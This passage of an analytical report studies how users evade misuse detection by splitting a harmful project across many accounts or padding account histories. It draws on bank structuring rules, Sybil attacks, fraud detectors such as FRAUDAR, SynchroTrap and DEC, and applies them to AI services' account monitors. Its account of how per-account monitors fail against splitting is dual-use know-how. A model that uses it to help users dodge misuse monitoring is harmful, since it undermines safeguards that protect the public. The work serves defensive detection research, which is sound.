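If a project has 40 pieces and the service would flag each piece alone 0.1% of the time, it can flag the whole project at most 3.9% of the time. To catch the project half the time, it would have to flag a typical piece about 1.7% of the time. It would also flag 1.7% of innocent people whose only request looked like one of those pieces.

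### False names in auctions and networks

Economists found a similar problem in online auctions, where one bidder can pretend to be several. An auction is "false-name-proof" if nobody can gain by bidding under more than one name. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) studies auctions in which people can bid on bundles of goods.

One well-known design, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, charges each winner for the loss that their presence causes to the other bidders. Suppose Alice values each of two paintings at $9, and Bob would pay $10 for the pair but nothing for one alone. If Alice bids under one name, she wins both paintings and pays $10, because Bob loses a pair worth $10 to him. If she bids $9 for each painting under a different name, she still wins both but pays only $2 in total. If either name dropped out, Bob would win with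 his $10 bid, which is $1 more than the other name's $9, so each name pays $1.

Yokoo and his co-authors proved that no false-name-proof auction of this kind can always give the goods to the people who value them most. Resistance to splitting is the equivalent property for a detector, and it also involves a tradeoff, because a detector with this property has to give up on catching compositional harm.

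Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur argued that in a computer network with no central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. Requiring each identity to solve a difficult puzzle helps only if they all have to do it at the same time. Even then, a participant with ten times the minimum computing power can pose as ten.

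An AI company is in a better position than such a network because it issues the accounts itself and can require something scarce for each one. But requiring an email address that anyone can create for free is little better than having no check.

### How linking and costly accounts help

The proof assumes that the service judges every account separately. If the service can instead link all of a user's accounts and pool their activity, it sees the same history however the user divides it, so the rule no longer needs to resist splitting. A sum or a checklist can then catch compositional harm without flagging any single piece.

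When a service links accounts imperfectly, the number of separate groups matters more than the number of accounts. If the service sorts a user's 25 accounts into five groups, the user has divided the project only five ways, and the service can catch it with a rule that flags a fifth of the project.

Linking also makes each extra account a risk to the others, because a flag on one of the 25 accounts could expose all of them if linking is perfect. Without linking, the user would still have the other 24.

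Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, study a related effect between different people. A few students who falsely claim to be top of their class may go unnoticed, but many such claims may lead the university to check them all. The model therefore subtracts an extra penalty from each user's payoff, based on what everyone else does. Similarly, if many unrelated users copy padding from each other, it could become a recognisable pattern. When a user splits a project, this kind of penalty falls on all of their own accounts.

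The proof also assumes that users can keep dividing a history for free. If every account costs $a$ and the project is worth $V$, the user can afford at most $V/a$ accounts. If the project has $h$ pieces, at least one of those accounts must contain

$$\frac{h\,a}{V}$$

pieces or more. For a project with 40 pieces that is worth $20, and accounts that cost $5 each, this comes to ten pieces. The service can therefore flag accounts with ten or more pieces and leave everyone with fewer alone. To stay below ten, the user would need at least five accounts, which would cost $25. The rule doesn't resist splitting in the strict sense, but splitting no longer pays.

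Dividing the work may also make it harder to complete, as it did in Brown and co-authors' tests when a weak supervisor model used 20 workers instead of 10. If later steps depend on earlier answers, the user also has to copy material from one account to another, and the service can use the repeated text to link the accounts.

Costly accounts work best against projects of low value. If the same 40-piece project were worth $2,000, the user could give every piece its own account for a total of $200. The service would then have to rely on linking accounts, or charge more than $50 per account, which many honest customers would refuse to pay.

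## What have banks and review sites learned about padding and splitting?

Banks had to deal with splitting decades before AI companies did. Since 1970, US law has required them to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the limit is public. By the mid-1980s, criminals were avoiding the reports by breaking large sums into smaller ones (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023, *Searching for Smurfs*). Bankers call this structuring or smurfing.

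### The rules against structuring

US federal regulations, published in eCFR's *Aggregation*, require a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Transactions at all of the bank's US branches count together. If someone deposits $6,000 at one branch and a friend deposits $5,000 for them at another on the same business day, the bank must treat this as a single $11,000 deposit, provided it knows of the connection. The rule depends on the bank linking the transactions to one person, just as pooling at an AI company depends on linking accounts.

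Splitting transactions to avoid the reports has itself been a crime since 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who structures a transaction with one or more financial institutions "for the purpose of evading" the reports, or who helps or tries to do so. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person also breaks another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

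The law doesn't require the money to come from crime. In 2015, the Lincoln Daily News reported that prosecutors had charged Dennis Hastert, a former speaker of the House of Representatives, with structuring withdrawals of more than $950,000. But the purpose requirement protects people whose deposits are small for ordinary reasons, such as a shop that deposits $8,000 every evening because it took in $8,000 that day.

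Structuring is also a poor way to avoid attention. A bank reports a large deposit on a routine form, but a series of deposits just under the limit can lead it to file a suspicious activity report. Ruehsen and Murphy (2024) write in *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash?* that banks' software easily detects the amounts, the frequency and the use of several branches.

### How customers respond to a threshold

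If people keep their transactions below a threshold, there should be more transactions than expected just under it and fewer than expected just above it. Economists call the excess "bunching". To measure it, they use the number of transactions at sizes further from the threshold to estimate how many there would be near it if the threshold didn't exist.

Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, did this with cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2019, the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, recommended that exchanges check the identity of customers who make transactions of at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted this threshold, some required exchanges to check everyone, and others had no rule yet. Nershi compared trades from July and August 2020 on 22 exchanges under these different rules.

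For most currencies, Nershi sorted the trades around the threshold into bins 10 dollars or euros wide and measured the excess in the 100 dollars or euros just below it:

$$\hat b = \frac{\text{actual trades} - \text{expected trades}}{\text{expected trades per bin}}$$

Exchanges with a threshold showed significant bunching in five of six combinations of cryptocurrency and ordinary currency. Exchanges that checked everyone or nobody showed no excess below 1,000 dollars. This difference is good evidence that customers were reacting to the rule and not just to a round number.

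Nershi's main estimates, which run from about 2 to 8, mean about 20% to 80% more trades than expected. Nershi describes them as two to eight times as many trades as expected, but the formula divides by the expected trades in only one of the range's ten bins. The most extreme exchange that Nershi illustrates, Coinmetro in Estonia, had an estimate of 58.8, or nearly seven times the expected number of trades.

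The British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold on July 10, 2020, during the data collection. Among Bitcoin trades near $1,000, the share that fell in the $10 just below it rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to unregulated exchanges. For Ethereum, the share rose by 3.4 points. Nothing similar happened below $500 or $1,500. However, the comparison covers only two exchanges on the islands and nine days before the change, and Bitcoin trades there already showed some bunching in those nine days.

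The identity check was free, and a customer who passed it once could then trade any amount. People who stayed below the threshold therefore probably wanted to remain unidentified, though some may only have wanted privacy. Bunching just below the threshold shows that a group of customers responded to the rule, but it doesn't show which of them were laundering money.

Jensen and colleagues looked for the same pattern around thresholds that customers aren't supposed to know. Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, uses confidential limits to decide which transactions its staff should review. The researchers examined about 300,000 transactions of two types and found no significant bunching below the real limits.

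In tests on simulated data, their method detected structuring every time when customers had split 0.5% of the transactions. At 0.1%, it detected structuring in the larger data set with two of three settings, but missed all 49 split transactions in the smaller one. A few careful customers at Spar Nord could therefore have escaped notice. The method also assumes that people who know a limit stay just under it. Still, the contrast with the cryptocurrency exchanges supports keeping thresholds secret, as long as no employee leaks them.

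Moving a threshold can also drive customers away. In March 2025, the US Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $200 or more, according to the law firm Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN’s reporting order* (2026). After the order expired, a second one set the limit at $1,000. In July 2026, an appeals court upheld a block on enforcement. Law360's *9th Circ. Rule Block Unlikely To Defer FinCEN Cartel Focus* (2026) reports that the court thought the business that sued was likely to suffer lasting harm, partly because it was losing customers who were wary of the reports. Some of those customers may have been hiding illegal activity, but a $200 limit also affects people cashing a pay cheque.

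Some lawmakers, by contrast, want to raise the $10,000 limit to reduce banks' paperwork, Roland (2026) reports in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. A Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *STREAMLINE Act*, would raise it to $30,000.

### Random checks instead of a threshold

Nershi suggests replacing the threshold with random checks that become more likely as transactions get larger. With the right formula, splitting gains nothing. Suppose that a bank checks a transaction of $s$ dollars with probability

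$$p(s) = 1 - 0.05^{\,s/10{,}000}$$

A single deposit of $10,000 has a 95% chance of being checked. If the customer makes 20 deposits of $500 instead, each one has only a 14% chance, but the chance that at least one is checked is still 95%. Adding harmless transactions doesn't lower that chance either.

This rule resists both padding and splitting, which seemed impossible for a detector that also catches compositional harm. It works because the harm from laundering is proportional to the amount of money rather than compositional, and the bank knows the amount of every transaction. An AI company has no such measure for a request, because a request's importance can depend on what else the user obtains.

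The drawback is that 14% of honest customers would face a check when they deposited $500. That rate may be acceptable for a quick identity check, but hardly for an account ban.

### Mixing illegal money with a real business's takings

Criminals can avoid structuring by owning a business that takes a lot of cash, such as a restaurant, and depositing illegal money along with its takings. This is called commingling, the financial form of padding. Some US businesses are exempt from the reports on large cash deposits, which makes commingling even harder to detect.

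Suppose that a restaurant's honest takings average $20,000 a week, with a standard deviation of $2,000, and its owner adds $1,000 of illegal cash each week. If the bank knew the true average, a year of deposits would be quite revealing. The evidence would be

$$d = \frac{1{,}000 \times \sqrt{52}}{2{,}000} \approx 3.6$$

But the bank has never seen this restaurant's deposits without the illegal money, so it can only compare its current deposits with those of similar restaurants, whose averages might have a standard deviation of $5,000. Then $d$ is about 0.2, and further years of deposits barely increase it. This is the same problem as with the toxicologist and the pastry chef. An investigator would need separate evidence, such as how much food the restaurant buys.

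Ruehsen and Murphy used the Covid-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. When restaurants and concert venues closed in spring 2020, launderers could no longer pass off illicit cash as these businesses' income. If many turned to structuring, banks should have started to report more of it. The researchers examined ten years of monthly reports with two statistical methods for finding lasting shifts. Reports from banks began to rise in April 2020, and reports from money services businesses shifted upwards in June. Banks filed 53% more structuring reports a year in 2021–2023 than in 2014–2019.

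The timing fits their explanation, but the reports are of suspected crimes, not proven ones. Banks may also have searched harder, although Ruehsen and Murphy doubt that this could explain the whole increase. The banks' reports also stayed high after most businesses had reopened, which is harder to explain. Ruehsen and Murphy point out that some businesses closed for good and that others now take more electronic payments, but a lasting change in how banks report would produce the same pattern.

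If they are right, a service can benefit from making padding harder even when it can't stop the misuse directly, because some users will switch to splitting, which may be easier to detect. Relaxing checks for established customers can instead encourage padding. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the US Treasury is considering reporting thresholds that depend on how long a bank has known a customer. This would spare small banks some paperwork but also make a long, ordinary-looking history more valuable to a launderer.

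### How FRAUDAR finds fake reviews and followers

A company that sells fake reviews or followers controls many accounts and uses them for many clients. It can pad the accounts' histories by using them to review popular products or follow celebrities. Fraud researchers call this "camouflage".

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector of the same name that this padding doesn't weaken. Hooi, Shin and colleagues (2017) published a longer version of the paper, *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*. The detector treats a review site as a network in which each review links an account to a target, such as a restaurant. It ignores the text of the reviews and looks for a group of accounts and targets with unusually many links between them.

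For a group $S$ that contains $|S|$ accounts and targets in total, the suspicion score is

$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(i,j)} \frac{1}{\ln(d_j + 5)}$$

The sum covers every link between an account $i$ and a target $j$ that are both in the group, and $d_j$ is the number of links to $j$ from anyone on the site. Links to popular targets count for less, because a famous restaurant naturally has many reviews.

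Suppose that 50 fake accounts each review the same ten restaurants, and each restaurant also has 50 honest reviews. Each restaurant then has 100 reviews, so each review counts $1/\ln 105 \approx 0.215$. The 500 fake reviews add up to 107.4. Dividing by the 60 members of the group (50 accounts and ten restaurants) gives a score of 1.79.

Now each account adds 90 reviews of other places. Only a tenth of its reviews are fake, so a detector that used the average would find the account far less suspicious. FRAUDAR's score for the group stays at 1.79 because the new links lead out of the group, so they aren't in the sum, and they don't change how many reviews the ten restaurants have. Hooi and colleagues prove that this holds for any amount of padding as long as the weight of a link depends only on its target. If the weight also depended on how many reviews the account had written, padding would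 work.

| What the seller does | Score of the group |
|---|---|
| 50 accounts review all ten restaurants | 1.79 |
| Each account also reviews 90 other places | 1.79 |
| All 50 accounts also review one product that has 10,000 reviews | 1.85, with the product included |
| 500 accounts review one restaurant each | 0.21 |

In the third row, the padding backfires because all the accounts chose the same popular product, which makes the group denser. Hooi and colleagues also found in their tests that padding aimed at popular products was easier to detect than other padding. This effect can also put an honest product in the flagged group.

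The last row shows FRAUDAR's main weakness, which is splitting. When the seller spreads the restaurants' same 500 fake reviews across ten times as many accounts, the score falls by a factor of 8.5. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) also reports that fraudsters can exploit FRAUDAR by reducing the overlap between their accounts in this way. FRAUDAR therefore resists padding but not splitting, like the sum and the checklist, and the defence against splitting is that 500 accounts cost the seller more than 50.

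### What FRAUDAR guarantees

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so FRAUDAR starts with all the accounts and targets and repeatedly removes whichever one contributes least to the total. It then returns the highest-scoring group it came across. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group scores at least half as much as the best possible one.

That gives a limit on hidden fraud. Let $g^*$ be the score of the group that FRAUDAR returns, and suppose that at least a share $\lambda$ of each client's links are fake. A group of $m$ fake accounts and $n$ clients can then have at most

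$$2(m+n)\,g^*\ln\!\left(\frac{m}{\lambda} + 5\right)$$

links between them. If $g^*$ is 0.5, then 50 accounts and ten restaurants, with half of the reviews fake, can have at most 279 links out of a possible 500. On data from TripAdvisor, a travel review site, 50 fake accounts serving between 100 and 1,000 clients would have to leave out more than 98% of the possible links to stay under the limit.

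Hooi and colleagues prove that any group above the limit would have raised $g^*$, which is weaker than their claim that such a group is certain to be detected. FRAUDAR could still return a group of honest people if they were densely connected enough, such as members of a club who all review the same places. Another of their theorems shows that FRAUDAR will return at least one fraudulent account or client if the fraud is more than twice as dense as the densest honest group. How much fraud can go undetected on a site therefore depends largely on how tightly connected its densest honest group is.

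### Tests on Amazon and Twitter

Hooi and colleagues first added 200 fake accounts and 200 clients to a sample of 2,000 users and 2,000 products from Amazon. They tested random padding, padding aimed at popular products, and hijacked accounts, where the honest owner's real history serves as padding. FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95 in every case when at least 4% of the possible fake links were present. However, the accounts with random or popular-product padding had only about one harmless link for every fake one, so the guarantee against heavy padding comes from the proof, not this experiment.

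They then ran FRAUDAR on a copy of Twitter from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed. The group contained 68% of all possible follows between the two sets, or nearly 12 million.

To check whether the group was fraudulent, the researchers inspected 125 accounts from each side, mixed with accounts from outside the group. The labellers didn't know which accounts came from the group and looked only at profiles and tweets, which FRAUDAR doesn't use.

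| Accounts | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the group | 57% |
| Accounts they followed | 40% |
| Outsiders with similar numbers of followers | 25% |
| Random outsiders | 12% |

Among the followers whose tweets were still visible, 62% had advertised one of two services that sold followers, while such advertisements were very rare among the outsiders. This is strong evidence that FRAUDAR had found a real market that Twitter had largely left alone for seven years. But 43% of the followers in the group showed no clear sign of fraud, so banning the whole group could have hurt many honest people. The test also can't measure how much fraud FRAUDAR missed.

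### Detectors that learn from an account's neighbours

Many newer fraud detectors are graph neural networks, which judge an account partly by combining information about the accounts and items it is linked to. This makes dilution possible again. If an account has ten links to neighbours with a suspicion score of 0.9 and adds 90 links to neighbours with a score of 0.1, its neighbours' average score falls from 0.9 to 0.18.

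*Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020) calls this "relation camouflage" and presents a detector called CARE-GNN. CARE-GNN selects the neighbours most similar to the account before combining their information. Like a buffer detector, it depends on how good this first selection is.

*CAMERA* (2026) introduces a detector of the same name, which did better than its competitors on most of the test data. Several older methods that remove links between dissimilar accounts worked well on data from Reddit but poorly on data from Instagram. A filter designed for one kind of padding may therefore fail on a site where fraudsters use another, such as writing text that sounds like an ordinary user's.

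*Financial Fraud Detection using Jump-Attentive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that fraudsters use camouflage in about 20% of financial fraud cases. In one example from a live system, a new fraudulent customer shared details such as card and phone numbers with a known fraudster. CARE-GNN scored the new customer 42 out of 100, and the paper's own detector scored them 61. This is a single case, and the two scores aren't directly comparable, because 42 could be above CARE-GNN's threshold for fraud while 61 is below the other detector's.

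These comparisons use fixed data, so they show how each detector handles padding that fraudsters had already used, not how fraudsters would respond to the detector itself. FRAUDAR's proof covers the much harder case of a seller who knows the whole network and the method, but it applies only to padding.

### What carries over to AI services

Like the law on structuring, an AI service's rules could depend on the user's purpose. The service could prohibit people from using several accounts to avoid its monitors and still let them keep separate accounts for work and home, but it would need evidence of their purpose. If accounts bunched just below a limit on the harmful share of requests, that would show that the limit had leaked, but not which accounts were padding.

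Banks can also link accounts more easily because they usually know who their customers are. Identity checks for AI accounts are less common and have their own drawbacks.

The biggest difference is that an AI model's answers don't have to come together anywhere the service can see. Someone can get parts of a project from 25 accounts and assemble them on their own computer. Fake reviews only help a restaurant if they appear on its page, so every account that a seller of fake reviews uses has to link to the client, and padding can't remove that link. Laundered money also has to reach its owner eventually.

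An AI company can treat groups of similar requests as substitute targets, much as Brown and co-authors' cross-account monitor does with its clusters. This works best for detecting model extraction, because many accounts ask for the same kind of answer. In a project with compositional harm, each account may ask about a different part, and the accounts then have no more in common than the 500 reviewers who each visited one restaurant.

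AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, sometimes have an identifiable target, such as a company's website or a codebase. If several accounts direct agents at the same target, the service could link those accounts. But colleagues who share a project would be linked in the same way, so a dense group of linked accounts is only a reason to look at what its members are doing.

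## What have social platforms learned about evasion by account holders?

Someone who loses an account on a social platform can often open another, whereas banks usually know who their customers are. Many people who evade these platforms' detectors have already lost an account, so they know they are screened. Studies of such people mostly find that an account is hard to judge on its own and that comparing accounts works much better, although the way researchers collected their data favours this result.

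### Coming back after a ban

Ban evasion means opening a new account to get around a ban. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied it on Wikipedia, where moderators record which accounts they have traced to the same person. The researchers extracted 8,551 pairs from these records, each made up of a banned account and the next account its owner opened, which moderators later banned too.

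Half of the owners came back within about five days. The new account was typically active for three and a half days and made six edits, compared with 18 days and 15 edits for the old one. But 31.8% of the new accounts lasted longer than the old ones. Their owners swore less than before and chose less similar usernames than other evaders did. They also returned to slightly more of the same pages, so their aim seems to have stayed the same.

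Niverthi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on timing, editing history and writing style. They left out usernames because these are easy to change.

| Task | Comparison group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a banned user will return | Other banned users | 0.78 |
| Recognise a returning user after three edits | Harmless new users | 0.85 |
| Recognise a returning user at the time of the second ban | Other malicious users | 0.90 |

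When Niverthi and colleagues gave a classifier a returning user's new account and about 50 recently banned accounts, the user's old account was among its top five choices 99% of the time. A real site would have to compare each newcomer with many more accounts. Suppose the classifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly matching an honest newcomer with any given banned account. If the errors are independent and the site checks each newcomer against 1,000 banned accounts, about 63% of honest newcomers would be wrongly matched with at least one. Niverthi and colleagues advise moderators not to punish anyone on suspicion of ban evasion alone.

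The data include only evaders whom moderators caught a second time, so they leave out people who came back and behaved well and people who hid successfully. The paper cites a Reddit statistic that moderators there identify only 10% of evaders. If Wikipedia's moderators do no better, the 31.8% could greatly understate how often evasion works.

Some of the "non-returning" users may also have returned unnoticed. They typically made three edits in four hours before their ban, so moderators had little to compare with a later account.

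### Running several accounts at once

A sockpuppet is an account whose owner has at least one other account on the same site. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) looked for sockpuppets among 2.9 million users of nine online communities, including the comment sections of CNN and Fox News. Nobody had labelled the accounts, so the researchers attributed two accounts to one person if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other. To avoid linking strangers who share a connection, they first removed the most heavily used IP addresses.

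This rule found 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups. A classifier that assessed one account at a time was weak at distinguishing sockpuppets from similar ordinary users (AUC 0.68). It was much better at picking out the partner of a known sockpuppet (AUC 0.91). Starting from known accounts also helped in Khilar's tests.

The 0.91 is probably somewhat too high because two accounts had to post in the same discussions to count as sockpuppets, and one of the classifier's features was how often they posted in the same threads. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing sockpuppets with ordinary users who had joined similar discussions. Their rule for identifying sockpuppets would still miss an owner who used a separate connection for each account or never posted from both in the same discussion.

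The study also tested whether owners keep one well-behaved account and one bad one. On average they didn't. Two sockpuppets with the same owner wrote more like each other than like an ordinary user. This suggests that people who split their activity don't automatically change how they write, so writing style can help link their accounts.

Many people who ran sockpuppets were not trying to deceive anyone. Kumar and colleagues classified 1,350 groups of sockpuppets by display name, and in 403 of them the names were nearly identical. Other users reported 3% of these accounts' posts, compared with 6% for sockpuppets with clearly different names. Some people used separate accounts for separate interests, so a correct link between two accounts is not by itself evidence of misuse.

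### Bots that post ordinary content

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, studied what amounts to padding on Twitter. They found 991 automated accounts promoting a candidate for mayor of Rome, 3,457 promoting a mobile app and 464 promoting products on Amazon. The political bots posted a few quotations, songs and videos a day and had thousands of followers, most of them real people. But whenever the candidate tweeted, the bots all retweeted it within minutes.

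Twitter had removed hardly any of these accounts. Years later, 95.2% to 99.6% of them still existed, depending on the group, compared with 96.5% of genuine accounts and 25.4% of a batch of simple fake followers.

People did no better. The researchers recruited 247 Twitter users who had passed a test on older spambots and genuine accounts. Three of them judged each account, and the majority decided how it was classified. They recognised 91% of the older spambots but only 24% of the new ones.

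The researchers also tested five automated detectors, including BotOrNot, a public tool that scores one account at a time. The table gives the share of bots each one found.

| Detector | Political bots | Amazon bots |
|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot, one account at a time | 20.8% | 95.0% |
| Another classifier, one account at a time | 17.0% | 40.9% |
| Clustering, mostly by the text of tweets | 35.8% | 30.6% |
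| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| "Digital DNA" | 97.2% | 85.8% |

Digital DNA, which several of the same researchers had developed, turns each account's sequence of actions into a string of letters, then looks for accounts that share an unusually long stretch of letters.

Comparing accounts was not enough. The detector in the third row mainly compared what accounts wrote, and these bots wrote much the same things as everyone else. The last two detectors compared what accounts did, and a bot still has to retweet the candidate no matter how many songs it posts in between.

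Half of the accounts in each test set were bots from a single campaign, which made the test easier for the group detectors. Khilar's tests showed that a campaign is harder to detect when it makes up a much smaller share of the accounts. Cresci and colleagues had also labelled the bots by comparing accounts with each other, so both the labels and the detectors could have missed a bot that didn't resemble the others.

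### Finding accounts that act together

Facebook used a similar idea on a much larger scale in SynchroTrap, a system that Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. SynchroTrap records each action as a user, a time and an object. The object is either a target, such as the page the user liked, or the IP address that the action came from. Two users' actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. If $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the actions of two users over a week, their similarity is

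$$\text{Sim}(i,j) = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

where the top counts the matched actions and the bottom counts all actions, with each matched pair counted once. The system connects every pair of users whose similarity is above a threshold. It then treats each connected group as a possible campaign.

Padding lowers this similarity. If two accounts follow the same 40 paying clients at about the same times and do nothing else, their similarity is 1. If each also follows 60 people the other doesn't, it falls to $40/160 = 0.25$. SynchroTrap can avoid this for logins and photo uploads by calculating similarity for one IP address at a time, so activity from other addresses doesn't count. For likes and follows, where a user normally acts only once on each target, it uses the overall score.

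In August 2013, the SynchroTrap detector found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples from each of the five activities SynchroTrap covered and confirmed at least 99% of the accounts as malicious in each. Other detectors already monitored three of these activities but had missed 76% to 98% of the accounts SynchroTrap found there.

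The system was built for large campaigns. Facebook ignored groups of fewer than 200 accounts because almost all the accounts in larger groups turned out to be malicious. The system would therefore have missed a project split across 25 accounts, however closely those accounts worked together.

Attackers can also spread their actions over more time, more targets or more IP addresses. Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits the damage even from someone with unlimited accounts. They prove that if the detection period contains $w$ time windows, the number of accounts that can act on one target without detection is below

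$$\binom{w}{\lfloor w/2 \rfloor}$$

For a week of one-hour windows, this limit is about $2 \times 10^{49}$ accounts, so the proof offers no practical protection. The true limit may be far lower, but the stronger argument is economic, because extra IP addresses cost money and customers who buy followers often set a deadline.

The number of accounts SynchroTrap caught for fake likes and Instagram follows fell after the first month, then settled at around 100,000 a week for each type of abuse. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers had run short of accounts or paused their campaigns. But detections would also have fallen if some attackers had learned to spread out their actions.

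### Fans and activists also act together

Real users can act in unison, as when a band's fans share a new video within minutes of its release or protesters post the same image on the same afternoon. Cresci and colleagues could confirm as bots only half of the accounts that retweeted the Roman candidate, so many of the others may have been real supporters.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, accept that their method finds coordination whether its purpose is harmful or not. The method first links accounts to things they share, such as images, hashtags or usernames. It then connects accounts that share unexpectedly many of them. To avoid flagging ordinary fans, an investigator can:

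- give popular items less weight, since many unrelated people mention the same celebrity
- ignore accounts with too little activity to compare
- keep only the strongest connections between accounts
- require two kinds of similarity at once, such as the same hashtags at the same times

Each of these steps also makes it easier to miss real campaigns. Pacheco and colleagues used the second step when they studied the 2019 Hong Kong protests, excluding accounts that had tweeted fewer than five images. They also recommend that a person inspect every suspicious group.

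The choice of behaviour matters as much as the filtering. Changing a Twitter username is normal, but Pacheco and colleagues found 23 accounts that had taken the same username within five days, which fans have little reason to do. In another group, six accounts shared seven usernames, some of which appeared to support Donald Trump and others to oppose him. The accounts were trying to raise money from both sides.

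SynchroTrap's measured precision suggests that fans rarely ended up in its large groups, at least with the strict thresholds Facebook chose. Facebook also responded cautiously, asking accounts in those groups to pass a test such as a CAPTCHA and cancelling only the actions that matched the rest of the group's.

This caution also mattered because many of the accounts belonged to victims, who might want them back. In a sample of accounts that had installed harmful apps, attackers had taken over 64% through malware or by tricking the owner. The sample may have been as small as 14 accounts, because all of the published percentages are multiples of one fourteenth.

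### Judging an account by its connections

Detecting small groups, and accounts that act at different times, requires another approach. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system of the same name (DEC) that classifies an account by the people and things connected to it. A spammer can send fewer friend requests, but can't easily change how many their friends send.

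DEC starts with an account's friends, groups, photos, devices and IP addresses, then looks at what is connected to those. It samples up to 50 connections for each feature and summarises them with statistics such as averages and percentiles. This produces more than 20,000 features per account. DEC leaves out the account's own features, partly because they would dominate the model's decisions, as in an earlier experiment where a spam detector learned to flag almost everyone who posted a link.

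Percentiles of friends' account ages make padding harder. Suppose 20 of an account's 50 friends are week-old fakes and the other 30 are real people who joined years ago. The average age of the friends' accounts may look normal, but the 25th percentile is still one week. To raise it, the owner would have to add enough real friends that the fakes made up less than a quarter of the total. Real people can refuse friend requests, and many refusals look suspicious.

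DEC learns in two stages. First, a neural network trains on tens of millions of easy-to-obtain but imperfect labels and condenses the features into a short list of numbers. A second model then learns from 240,000 accounts labelled by human reviewers. The test below used 60,000 accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks, half of them abusive.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
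|---|---|---|
| The account's own behaviour | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| Connections, first stage only | 0.89 | 22% |
| Connections, both stages | 0.90 | 50% |

The two versions of DEC have almost the same AUC, but the second finds more than twice as many abusive accounts at a precision Facebook could use. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many people.

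Abusive accounts are much rarer on Facebook itself than in this test. The last row implies a false-positive rate of about 2.6%. If 5.2% of accounts were abusive, precision at the same threshold would be only about 51%. DEC's precision on the live site stayed above 97% over a month of measurements, so Facebook presumably used a stricter threshold and caught a smaller share of abusive accounts.

The estimated effect of DEC is consistent with this. During that month, 3.8% of Facebook accounts were abusive, and Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2% without DEC, a reduction of 27%. The estimate assumes that the accounts DEC removed would otherwise have stayed. DEC acts on the accounts that remain after much larger removals. Xu and colleagues note in their conference slides that Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes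 of registration.

Attackers had sometimes adapted to Facebook's earlier detectors within hours. The researchers saw no sign of attackers adapting to DEC during the month they studied, and received no reports of it in more than two years of use. This is encouraging, but attackers who adapted successfully might have gone unreported.

Judging people by their connections can also seem unfair, and someone might try to get a victim banned by surrounding them with fake friends. Xu and colleagues reply that refused friend requests don't count, that a single bad connection isn't enough and that people can ask for a human review. DEC is also weaker on accounts with few connections, because it has little data about them.

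### Learning from past enforcement

More than half of DEC's approximate labels for abuse came from Facebook's existing rules, such as limits on how fast people send friend requests. A detector that learns from these labels may mainly find the kinds of abuse the rules already catch. When reviewers checked a sample of the labels, 90% to 95% were correct, but this check did not cover abuse the rules had missed.

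Random sampling is a better answer. Facebook's reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day, flagged or not. The 3.8% estimate comes from these samples, so it includes abusive accounts that every detector had missed. Reviewers also labelled randomly chosen accounts for DEC's second training stage.

But random sampling can only reveal evaders whom the reviewers recognise. The paid participants in Cresci and colleagues' study missed three quarters of the bots that posted ordinary content. Facebook's specialist reviewers see hundreds of signals about each account, so they should do much better, but it is unclear how much better because nobody has a complete list of abusive accounts to compare with their verdicts.

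### Accounts run by language models

All of these studies predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they don't measure how well the detectors work against accounts run by modern language models, though they suggest which signals are most at risk.

Writing style is probably the weakest signal for linking accounts. Niverthi and colleagues used it partly because changing style takes more effort than changing a username. A language model removes most of that effort, and can also give every bot its own jokes and opinions instead of the same kinds of quotations. Language models can also help defenders by linking pseudonymous accounts through their text, as the 2026 study of deanonymisation reported. But if many honest people use the same model to write their posts, their accounts may start to look alike, which would produce more false links.

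Shared targets should be harder to disguise than shared wording or timing. A model can vary what 1,000 accounts say about a candidate and when they act, although varying the timing makes the campaign slower. The accounts still have to promote the same candidate.

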